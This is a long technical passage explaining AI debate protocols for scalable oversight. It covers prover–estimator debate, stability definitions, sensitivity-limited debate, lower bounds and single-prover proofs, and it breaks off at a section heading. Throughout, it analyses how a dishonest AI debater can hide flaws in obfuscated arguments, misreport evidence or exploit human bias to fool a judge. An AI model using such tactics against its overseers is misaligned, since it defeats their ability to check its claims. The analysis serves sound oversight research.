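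The contract procedure is also fragile, because a single "yes" among the 80,200 answers fails the contract. If raters saw a conflict in 0.1% of cases where there was none, a perfect contract would almost never pass. K is then at least as large as the number of questions, and the theorem saves no work. The procedure could instead use the answer that most of a large panel would give, which would make the answers fixed again, but only for questions on which the panel has a clear majority.

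For a K-Lipschitz procedure, honest debaters need time of order K²T log T. The judge needs time of order K² + l log T and must ask people on the order of K² questions. The protocol therefore saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. It has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates reduces the chance of error to about 2%.

The constant factor is very large. With the paper's numbers and K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to a single disputed question to catch errors of a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version could allow much larger errors. For example, 400 raters usually give the right share to within about 5 percentage points, and when K = 1, errors of that size in Alice's predictions would change the final probability by at most about 5 points.

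A Lean proof confirms that the protocol reaches the right answer with the required probability. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof measures time only by the number of questions put to human judgement. It also uses different constants from the original and takes its random numbers from a trusted source instead of from copies of the debaters. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

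These debate protocols do not correct a mistake that most people share. The theorems guarantee the result the procedure would give if people answered every question, and that result can be wrong. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving separates two questions: whether the full procedure would be safe, even if some of its answers changed slightly, and whether training with debate produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no". Irving's example is automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

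### Claims backed by a witness

So far the debaters have followed a procedure agreed in advance, but often an AI has to propose a solution as well as defend it. For example, a researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave the model to design the review. Alice then begins with a witness, which here is her plan and a justification for each part. Next, she writes a transcript of the procedure for checking the witness, and the debate continues as before.

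With fixed human answers, this form of debate covers every problem in NP, extended to allow questions to human judgement. Honest debaters need time of order T, and the judge needs the same resources as without a witness. With random answers and a K-Lipschitz checking procedure, it covers the corresponding version of MA, with the same resources as in the earlier theorem for random answers. If the claim is false, every possible witness fails the check, so Bob can point to an error whichever one Alice chooses. The theorems assume that an honest Alice already has a witness, so they don't count the work of finding one. If she doesn't have one, she may lose a debate about a true claim.

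Barnes and Christiano argued that debaters limited to polynomial time could convince a judge only of claims in MA. These theorems stay within that limit, but they save human time because the judge checks one step instead of all T.

### The length of the transcript

An AI may reach an answer by a shortcut that no person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a skill learned from a vast collection of text. The model uses the skill almost instantly, but explaining it in steps that people can judge might take a number of steps comparable to the size of the collection. If ordinary computers can simulate any physical computation with only a polynomial slowdown, as is usually assumed, then human-sized steps can replace the shortcut with only a polynomial increase in computation. That increase can still be impractical, since n¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial and is already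 about 10³⁰ for n = 2.

The transcript can also become too long even when every step is easy to judge. The same post describes Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice this. A procedure that compares clauses in pairs could miss a power that five clauses grant only in combination. Checking every set of five clauses in a 400-clause contract would add about 83 billion questions to the transcript.

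In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that under this protocol, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate, in which Alice explains only the parts that Bob challenges.

How much recursion would save depends on the shape of the argument. If Alice divides each claim into q subclaims and the division goes d levels deep, there are q^d claims at the bottom. In a recursive debate she states q subclaims in each of d rounds, or qd in total. With q = 10 and d = 6, the difference is large:

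| Protocol | Claims Alice writes | Bob's chance of exposing a single flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate, if Bob can tell which subclaim is false | 60 | certain |
| Recursive debate, if Bob has to guess | 60 | one in a million |
| Fully written-out argument | about a million | certain |

The first row shows how much work recursive debate was hoped to take, but the second row applies when Bob faces an obfuscated argument. To be sure of winning, he would have to work through the whole tree himself, which takes about q^d steps. Writing everything out therefore takes about as much work as making simple recursive debate reliable. A computer can handle a million claims, but 20 levels would produce 10²⁰, so later protocols return to recursion and change what Bob has to do in each round.

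## Debate in which the challenger estimates probabilities

A debater who can't tell which part of an argument is false can still estimate how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) built a protocol on this idea, called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue. She gains only if she knows where Bob's probabilities are wrong and in which direction. She doesn't know this when her argument is obfuscated, because she can't find its flaw either.

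The main theorem of the 2025 preprint relied on a faulty definition of a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in a new version in July 2026.

### How a debate runs

Under the corrected rules, the parties first agree on how the answers to subclaims combine into a verdict on the main claim. They also fix the depth d and the sensitivity ρ. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". Each round then has four steps:

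1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A trusted source of random numbers draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse, and if she said "about right", it is zero.
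4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the next claim, with the probability Bob has just given it.

At the last claim in the debate, human judgement replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for that claim, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute. The debate is a zero-sum game between Alice and Bob.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round and reach 1 at the last check, so the round before it has a stake of 1/ρ and the one before that 1/ρ². Alice also gets an opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

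Suppose the question is whether a library's roof leaked last winter. The parties agree to answer "yes" if at least three of four pieces of evidence are genuine: a repair bill, dated photographs, water-damaged books and emails from staff. In fact, all four are genuine. There is one round before the final check, and ρ is 2, so the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If Bob is honest, he estimates the probability at 100% throughout, and Alice earns only the opening 0.25.

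If Bob lies and gives the leak a probability of only 20%, Alice's opening reward falls to 0.05 on average. She says that his figure is too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the evidence, the verdict is 1 and Alice earns ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4.

Or he might keep his story consistent by claiming an 80% chance that at least two pieces of evidence fail. The least conspicuous way is to spread this evenly over all the pairs, which gives each piece a 40% chance of failing. Alice earns nothing in this round, because the verdicts match his 20%. But she can pick the photographs and say that his 60% is too low. The judge finds that they are genuine, and she earns 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. In both cases she ends up with 0.45 instead of 0.25, because passing his error down a level halves it but the stake there is twice as large.

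### Stability and the error in the preprint

This only works if Bob can't hide a large error in the main claim behind tiny errors in the subclaims. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a random draw from Bob's distribution, and M the agreed rule. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if, for every e > 0 and every such distribution,

if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ e for each subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρe.

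The library argument has ρ = 2, since errors of 40% in the four pieces of evidence can produce an error of at most 80% in the verdict.

The probabilities in this definition are marginal, so each concerns one subclaim on its own, whereas the 2025 preprint used probabilities conditional on the answers to earlier subclaims. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose each piece of evidence in the library has a 10% chance of failing, whatever happened to the pieces before it. Two or more then fail only about 5% of the time, so the error shrinks as it moves up the argument, and the argument looks extremely stable.

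But Bob can claim that there is a 20% chance that two pieces fail together, with every pair equally likely. Each piece then fails only 10% of the time, so Alice can't expose an error of more than 10% in any one piece, although Bob's verdict is off by 20%. His conditional probabilities are far from the truth, because once one piece has failed, another is certain to fail. A definition of stability that covers only small conditional errors therefore misses this case, even though Alice challenges Bob on marginal probabilities, where his errors are smaller. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on this definition, because only the guarantee for an honest Alice relies on stability.

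### Spreading doubt evenly

In the simplest obfuscated argument, Alice makes ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that one of the ten is certainly false. The main claim is therefore false in every draw from his distribution, which is consistent with his position that it is false.

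Alice has to pick a subclaim. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, before multiplying by the stake. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. If she splits the subclaim into ten more, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. After six levels, he gives each subclaim a one-in-a-million chance of being false.

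In the debate about the 617-digit number, Bob can therefore use the fast test to put the probability that it is prime close to zero, and spread his doubt over the intervals without finding a factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the program contains bugs without being able to point to one.

Spreading his doubt evenly across the subclaims would be a poor strategy for Bob if Alice knew where the flaw was. She could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. Bob can protect himself by showing his estimates to a copy of Alice before he commits to them. If the copy picks the fourth subclaim and says 90% is too high, he lowers that estimate.

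### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

The proof turns this kind of adjustment into a general method, using an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2020). Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says "30%" every day. Someone who sees only the forecasts and whether it rained can't tell the real weather from weather drawn at random with a 30% chance of rain. They could if they also had a barometer, because real rain follows falling pressure.

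Formally, a predictor p gives a probability for each case i. A test t looks at the case, an outcome and the predictor, and returns 0 or 1. The predictor is indistinguishable from the truth, for a chosen set of tests and a tolerance δ, if every test in the set satisfies

|P(t(i, o, p) = 1) − P(t(i, o′, p) = 1)| ≤ δ,

where o is the real outcome and o′ is drawn from the predicted probabilities.

In the debate, the tests are calculations that use Alice's own strategy, such as which subclaim she would pick and whether she would say Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she could regularly profit from his estimates, her strategy would be a test that distinguished them from the truth. So if Bob's estimates pass every such test to within δ, she gains less than 2δ per round on average, however she splits her claims. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are true for this to hold.

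To construct such a Bob, the proof starts with all 2^q combinations of answers equally likely. Each step takes a test that distinguishes these estimates from the truth by at least δ and shifts the probabilities to correct the difference, until no such test remains. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of reducing error step by step, shows that this process stops after at most on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. Bob makes these corrections by calling Alice's strategy, so his size depends on the number of corrections and not on how complicated Alice is.

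However, the search for corrections uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, so training would have to find him by other means. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the question of whether some natural assumption would allow a polynomial-time method, and suggests that exponential time is probably necessary without one.

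### The theorem

Let n be the length of the question in bits, and η a small allowance for error. The theorem has one guarantee for an honest Alice and one against a dishonest one:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the share of questions she answers correctly. His strategy is a circuit with on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² gates, each of which may call Alice's strategy.

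With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice gets a reward of at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she answers 20% of questions wrongly and η is 0.00125, Bob can limit her reward to 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.00125 = 0.05125, so she would do better to be honest. If η were 0.0625, the limit would be 0.1125, well above the honest minimum, and the theorem would no longer show that honesty is better for her. So η has to be a small fraction of the threshold 1/ρ^(d+1).

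Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that fraction as ε, so η = ε/ρ^(d+1). They show that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob gives nearly his best reply to it, and Alice can't gain much by committing to a different one. With ε = 2%, she is right on more than 90% of questions.

The equilibrium result sets a high standard for Alice's knowledge. With ε = 2% and ρ = 2, her arguments can be unstable on at most one question in 800 with three levels, or one in 6,400 with six. The same limits apply to questions where she can't answer every subclaim. On such questions she may lose far more than the small reward she earns on the others, so even a few could cancel the benefit of being honest.

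### What Bob costs

Substituting ε/ρ^(d+1) for η gives a circuit of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²·ρ^(2d+2)/ε². The table assumes q = 4, a 1,000-bit question, ε = 2% and a value of 1 for the unspecified constant factor.

| Sensitivity ρ | Depth d | Honest Alice's minimum reward | Gates in Bob's circuit | Claims at the bottom of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 9 × 10¹³ | 64 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/128 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4,096 |
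| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 64 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/16,384 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4,096 |

Each extra level multiplies the computation required by a little more than ρ². Doubling ρ multiplies the computation by 256 at three levels and by 16,384 at six. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. It is 4,096 for four subclaims but about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so Alice has to split her claims into small groups.

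For trees as small as these, Bob could check every claim with far less computation than the theorem allows him. The circuit's size relative to the tree falls with depth only if ρ² is less than q, because the tree grows by a factor of q per level. With q = 8 and ρ = 2, the circuit becomes smaller than the tree at 63 levels, by which point both have more than 10⁵⁶ parts. The formula is an upper limit from one method of proof, and a trained model might estimate well with much less computation, but the theorem would then give no reason to believe that its estimates were good.

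The advantage is clearer in how often training would produce a useful signal. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a Bob who guesses where to attack exposes a single flaw once in a million debates. If the argument has a sensitivity of 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/128 per debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of rounds. In this example, ρ^d is 64.

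### A guarantee about averages

The soundness guarantee concerns Alice's average reward over a given distribution of questions. If Alice is right 90% of the time, she may still be wrong on the questions that matter most, and the theorem does not identify which ones she gets wrong. An overseer could accept this more easily when a model answers thousands of similar questions than when the decision to deploy a new system depends on one answer.

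Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues, whose later protocol avoids both limitations, point out that this dependence can be complicated and that equilibria with this dependence are harder to reach in training. A Bob who could beat an earlier version of Alice may lose to the current one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, but their small models still barely learned.

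Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using Alice's average reward to judge whether training has worked. If she has no stable argument that she understands, a good Bob will keep her average reward below the threshold. A high reward is harder to interpret, because Alice may be telling the truth or Bob may be estimating badly. Before trusting a high reward, a developer would need separate evidence that Bob is close to his best reply.

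Bob also can no longer argue, since he only supplies probability estimates. In the 2018 game he could answer a suggested vacation in Alaska with one in Bali, and with cross-examination he could expose a contradiction. AISI lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation.

### If Alice knows more than Bob

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one language model would. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. Irving accepted that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, and that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

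In the theorem, Bob gets this knowledge by calling Alice's strategy as often as he needs. As in the 2018 game, Bob can't be much weaker than Alice, however weak the judge is. A developer who trains both from the same model can probably meet this condition at the start, but an overseer who uses an older, more trusted model as Bob can't assume it holds.

Charlie Steiner raised the separate problem that people may be biased in predictable ways, such as rating gloomy statements as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she can lead the debate to a point where human judgement contradicts itself. Bob must then disagree with either the raters or his own earlier estimates, and he loses in both cases. Irving called this a big issue and hoped that new protocols could withstand some kinds of systematic error.

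### True arguments that earn nothing

A true claim may have no stable argument, or none that Alice knows. When every step in a chain of reasoning must be right, small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is as large as the number of subclaims. If the developers have set a lower ρ, an honest Alice who relies on such a chain is no longer guaranteed her reward, even if both debaters know that she is right. This makes the protocol less useful but does not increase the reward for lying.

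Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscation problem with Christiano in 2020, thought for this reason that the result should not much change anyone's view of the problem. For Barnes, the difficulty had always been to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, not just to reject both. Barnes would like a protocol that trusts a long, fragile argument if the debaters could quickly have found any flaw in it, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. Irving agreed. The theorem lets Bob answer an obfuscated argument without searching the whole tree, which is more than just ignoring suspicious arguments, but it doesn't provide a way to establish the true claims that depend on fragile arguments, which were Barnes's concern.

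The number of truths lost depends on how often stable arguments exist, which nobody has measured. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof that the judge can't. They argue about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can present a correct proof that the book doesn't use, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test.

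AISI expects most practical reasoning to contain at least one unstable step. For example, an AI may restate a problem before gathering evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, all the evidence is about the wrong problem. The 2025 theorems assumed that everyone, including Bob, already knew the right answer at such steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

The preprint also proposed making arguments stable by gathering many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Asking the judge about each piece can't establish that the pieces are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, works out what happens if they aren't. If eleven pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If all eleven rest on the same source,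 the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence from that source doesn't help. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

The corrected definition of stability already allows for errors that occur together. Under it, if each of eleven pieces of evidence supporting a claim has an error of 10%, the majority verdict can have an error of about 18%. Extra evidence can therefore keep errors from growing quickly but can't eliminate them.

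Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, where possible, debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, since a long chain of exact steps does no harm there, and use probabilities for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A legal opinion or a safety assessment often combines both kinds of claim, and its conclusion may still depend on a debatable reading of one sentence.

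## Debate that rejects arguments sensitive to small errors

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a debate protocol in which Bob no longer has to estimate probabilities. He can instead object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one of her subclaims at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The protocol covers the same problems as prover–estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees.

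### Measuring sensitivity

In the majority vote over 99 published studies, Alice says that 66 support her claim. If it is false, at least 17 of those answers are wrong, so one random check among the 66 exposes her at least 26% of the time. The result depends on the size of the majority she reports:

| Studies Alice counts in favour | Wrong answers needed to reverse the majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one check exposes a false claim |
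|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Li and colleagues use round figures for the two-thirds majority. At least a sixth of all the studies must be wrongly counted, all of them among the two thirds that Alice counted in favour. The chance that a random check of those two thirds finds an error is therefore at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and the sensitivity ρ is 4. If she counts only 50 of the 99 studies in favour, Bob can be certain only by checking all 50. Alice can avoid that objection by claiming a larger majority, but then she has to tell more lies, and Bob can find one more easily.

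The sensitivity in the table is the fractional block sensitivity, which also works for rules other than majority vote. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers reverses the verdict. When she counts 66 studies, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, and when she counts 50, each one is a sensitive block by itself.

Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, start from an older measure, the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. Only three blocks of 17 fit into 66 studies, so the older measure gives 3. The fractional version allows overlaps and gives each block S a weight w_S. It is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints:

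maximise Σ w_S over all sensitive blocks S, where every w_S ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the blocks that contain it have a total weight of at most 1.

In the example, every block of 17 studies can have the same weight, chosen so that the weights of the blocks containing each of the 66 studies add up to exactly 1. Each block's weight counts towards 17 studies, so the weights of all the blocks add up to 66/17, or about 3.9.

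A liar could use these weights to hide an error. If Alice picks a block at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and lies about every study in it, her verdict is always wrong. Yet the chance that she lied about any particular study is only 26%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this measure is the same as the ρ in their corrected definition of stability. The argument about the library roof had a sensitivity of 2 because two of its four pieces of evidence had to fail.

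Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same solution. Bob uses the dual to decide where to look:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all subclaims i, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the subclaims in each sensitive block have a total of at least 1.

With 66 studies in favour, tᵢ is 1/17 for each of them and 0 for the other 33, so the sum is again 66/17. With 50 in favour, tᵢ is 1 for each of the 50.

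### How a debate runs

The parties first agree on a rule for combining answers, a depth d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. People must be able to confirm easily that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the main claim. If Alice proposes a split for which they can't, she loses. She then answers the main question, and each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses if the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her verdict on the current claim.
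2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the verdict to her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the t values. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, human judgement settles the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The judge doesn't have to trust Bob's objection, because Bob can list sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ, and a computer can check the list. For a majority vote, the calculation is a simple division. For an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims, the linear program could have almost 2⁹⁹ constraints, so either the rule has to be simple or q has to be small.

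An honest Alice always wins if she can find suitable subclaims at each level, answer all of them correctly and stay within the sensitivity limit.

### Why a false claim is at risk

Suppose Alice's verdict on the current claim is wrong but her argument passes both tests. Let W be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting exactly those answers would flip her verdict to the true one, so W is a sensitive block. The tᵢ in W therefore add up to at least 1, and the tᵢ over all the subclaims add up to at most ρ because Bob had no objection. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in W with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice has to defend another wrong answer.

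This is true in every round. Unless Alice fails a test along the way, she is still defending a wrong answer after d rounds with probability at least ρ^(−d), and a human judge then identifies the answer as wrong.

With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, the tree has q^d = 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob's chance of exposing a false main claim in a single debate is at least 1/ρ^d = 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Running 293 debates, with one human answer each, catches a false claim at least 99% of the time.

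These figures assume that people's answers are fixed. If raters misjudged 1% of the final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. A developer would instead have to compare loss rates, which would be about 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these rates apart reliably takes well over a thousand debates.

### What changes for Bob and Alice

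Here Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are in W, whereas in the halving game behind the PSPACE theorem he had to work out which half of a computation was false.

Bob can use this to reply quickly to the obfuscated argument that none of ten intervals contains a factor of the 617-digit number. All ten answers must be right, so the sensitivity is 10. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and wins without factoring anything. Alice could stay within the limit by using four intervals per round, but she would need about 512 rounds to get down to single numbers. After three rounds, each interval would still contain about 10³⁰⁶ numbers, too many to check.

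The new protocol catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d) on every question, while the guarantee for prover–estimator debate is about averages. Bob can use the same method against any Alice. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Their results are purely theoretical.

Honesty is Alice's best strategy only if she has an honest argument whose sensitivity is within the limit. Suppose 55 of the 99 studies support the claim. The claim is true, but an honest count has a sensitivity of about 9, which is over the limit, so she loses. She would do better to report that 66 studies support it. Eleven of those 66 answers would be false, but in a one-round debate Bob would catch a false one only a sixth of the time. An overseer who accepts the conclusion therefore shouldn't assume that Alice reported the evidence accurately.

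### Why no protocol can ask far fewer questions

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the parties can learn about it only by asking questions. To make the checker as strong as possible, they combine the judge and an honest Bob into one party that sees the whole tree of claims and has unlimited computing time. The bound counts every question this party puts to human judgement, including Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Debate with a fully written-out argument is consistent with this bound because, although its judge asks only one question, Bob may have to predict all q^d answers.

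The studies example also shows why so many questions are necessary. Suppose there are three levels, and every true claim has 99 subclaims, 66 of which support it. Reversing 17 of the top subclaims is enough to reverse the main verdict. Reversing each of those takes 17 reversed subclaims at the next level, and reversing each of these takes 17 reversed human answers. That is 4,913 of the 970,299 answers, and a checker who asks only a few questions will probably miss them all.

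The general proof begins with a single argument step whose sensitivity is at least ρ. However the checker divides its attention among the subclaims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of it, because a block drawn in proportion to the linear program's weights contains any given subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. Repeating this reasoning inside each subclaim of that block, and so on down the tree, gives a set of human answers that can reverse the main verdict but gets at most 1/ρ^d of the attention. A checker that asks m questions therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any answer in the set.

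Now compare two worlds that differ only in those human answers. The correct verdicts are opposite, but Alice can say the same things in both, so the checker can't tell the worlds apart without asking about an answer in the set. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the lower bound is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, about 4.7 times as many. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different and that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

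Giving Bob a faster computer doesn't help, because the checker in the proof already has unlimited computing power. Knowing something about human judgement in advance could help. For example, a lawyer who finds one termination clause ambiguous will probably say the same about a nearly identical one, but the proof treats the two answers as unrelated. The black-box model also leaves out the knowledge that lets an expert see at a glance which study is flawed.

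The proof of IP = PSPACE depends on looking inside the computation. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for human judgement, because it would mean reading the code behind it. *How to Avoid Debate* makes more progress with oracles whose answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but people's answers may not follow one. Li and colleagues also leave open whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

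### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect empirical science and legal arguments, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, to have small values of ρ. This is plausible when the evidence is lopsided, but combining evidence doesn't guarantee a small ρ. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that dropping less than 1% of the data reverses some results of high-profile economics studies. *Meta-analyses in paediatric surgery are often fragile* measures how many patients' outcomes would have to change for each of 79 pooled analyses of earlier studies to gain or lose statistical significance. The median was five patients, and the median share was 0.77% of those included.

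If reversing a conclusion takes changes to at least 0.77% of the patients, the conclusion's sensitivity is at most about 130. It could be much lower if the same few patients are decisive in every case, because Bob could go straight to them. Statistical significance also has a sharp cut-off, so a looser claim, such as "the treatment probably helps", may be more stable.

When a simple majority vote is very stable, the judge may not need Alice. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol with one prover on majority votes and notes that the verifier could estimate such a vote without the prover by sampling about as many items. Alice is more useful when each study needs its own argument. Without her answers, the judge would have to estimate each sampled study's status from another sample, and the number of checks would multiply at each level.

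Long deductions are at the other extreme, since ρ is as large as the number of steps that have to be right. Splitting the argument differently doesn't lower ρ. A proof with 1,024 steps can be halved ten times, with a sensitivity of only 2 per round, but these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes describes a trade-off between stability and compactness, and says that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

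Some fragile arguments may have stable alternatives. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the human experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving notes that an algebraic encoding could create plenty of independent evidence for almost any claim, but that evidence would be useless if Alice couldn't answer the resulting subclaims.

The same question can also be stable for one answer and fragile for the other. In the 400-clause contract, the claim that nothing is wrong has a sensitivity of 80,200, because changing any one of the 80,200 answers would reverse it. The claim that something is wrong has a sensitivity of 1, because Alice can point to a single ambiguous clause or conflict and Bob can send that one to the judge. So an honest Alice can establish that a contract is faulty but not that it is faultless. She could defend the weaker claim that fewer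 than 1% of the answers reveal a problem. If none do, at least 802 answers would have to change to reverse the verdict, so the sensitivity is 100. But a contract could meet that standard and still contain a conflict that costs the client millions.

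## Proofs from a single AI when answers depend on human judgement

Every debate protocol needs a Bob who can challenge Alice and has a reason to do so. An overseer who trusts no AI system in that role must rely on a single prover. This is a small limitation for problems with exact definitions, because one prover is enough for everything in PSPACE, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. Relying on one prover becomes a problem when the answer depends on what people would say.

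### Checking a sum at a random point

The small game in which Alice and Bob set x, y and z had three clues: "x is yes or y is yes", "y is no or z is yes", and "y is yes or z is no". Three of the eight ways to fill in the variables satisfy all the clues. Suppose a prover claims that four do.

The verifier writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and turns the logic into arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The three clues together become

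P(x, y, z) = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)] × [1 − y(1 − z)] × [1 − (1 − y)z].

P is 1 if every clue holds and 0 if any fails, so its eight values add up to the number of solutions. Unlike the clues, P also has a value when x is 5, and the protocol depends on such values. To keep the numbers small, both sides work with remainders after division by a prime, say 101.

1. The prover adds up P over y and z, leaves x open and sends the resulting formula. The correct formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support a total of 4, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1.
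2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11 there and the correct one gives 6, so the prover now has to defend another false sum.
3. They do the same for y and then for z. If the random numbers are 5, 7 and 40, the verifier finally calculates P(5, 7, 40) and compares it with the value from the prover's last formula.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance that the first random number lets the prover escape detection is at most 1/101. The formulas for y and z can have degrees of up to 3 and 2, which adds at most 3/101 and 2/101 to that chance. The lie therefore goes undetected at most about 6% of the time, whatever formulas the prover sends.

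The prover can also use this method to prove that a puzzle has no solution, by showing that the sum is 0. Nobody can prove that by showing a list of values. For the puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clues, the conversation takes 100 rounds, and with a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability below one in 10²⁷. However, the prover has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

For games in which players take turns, "for all" becomes a product and "there is" becomes the formula for "or". Both quickly raise the degree of the formulas, so the full proof has extra steps to lower it. Since every problem in PSPACE translates into such a game, one prover is enough for any of them.

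### Why human judgement breaks the proof

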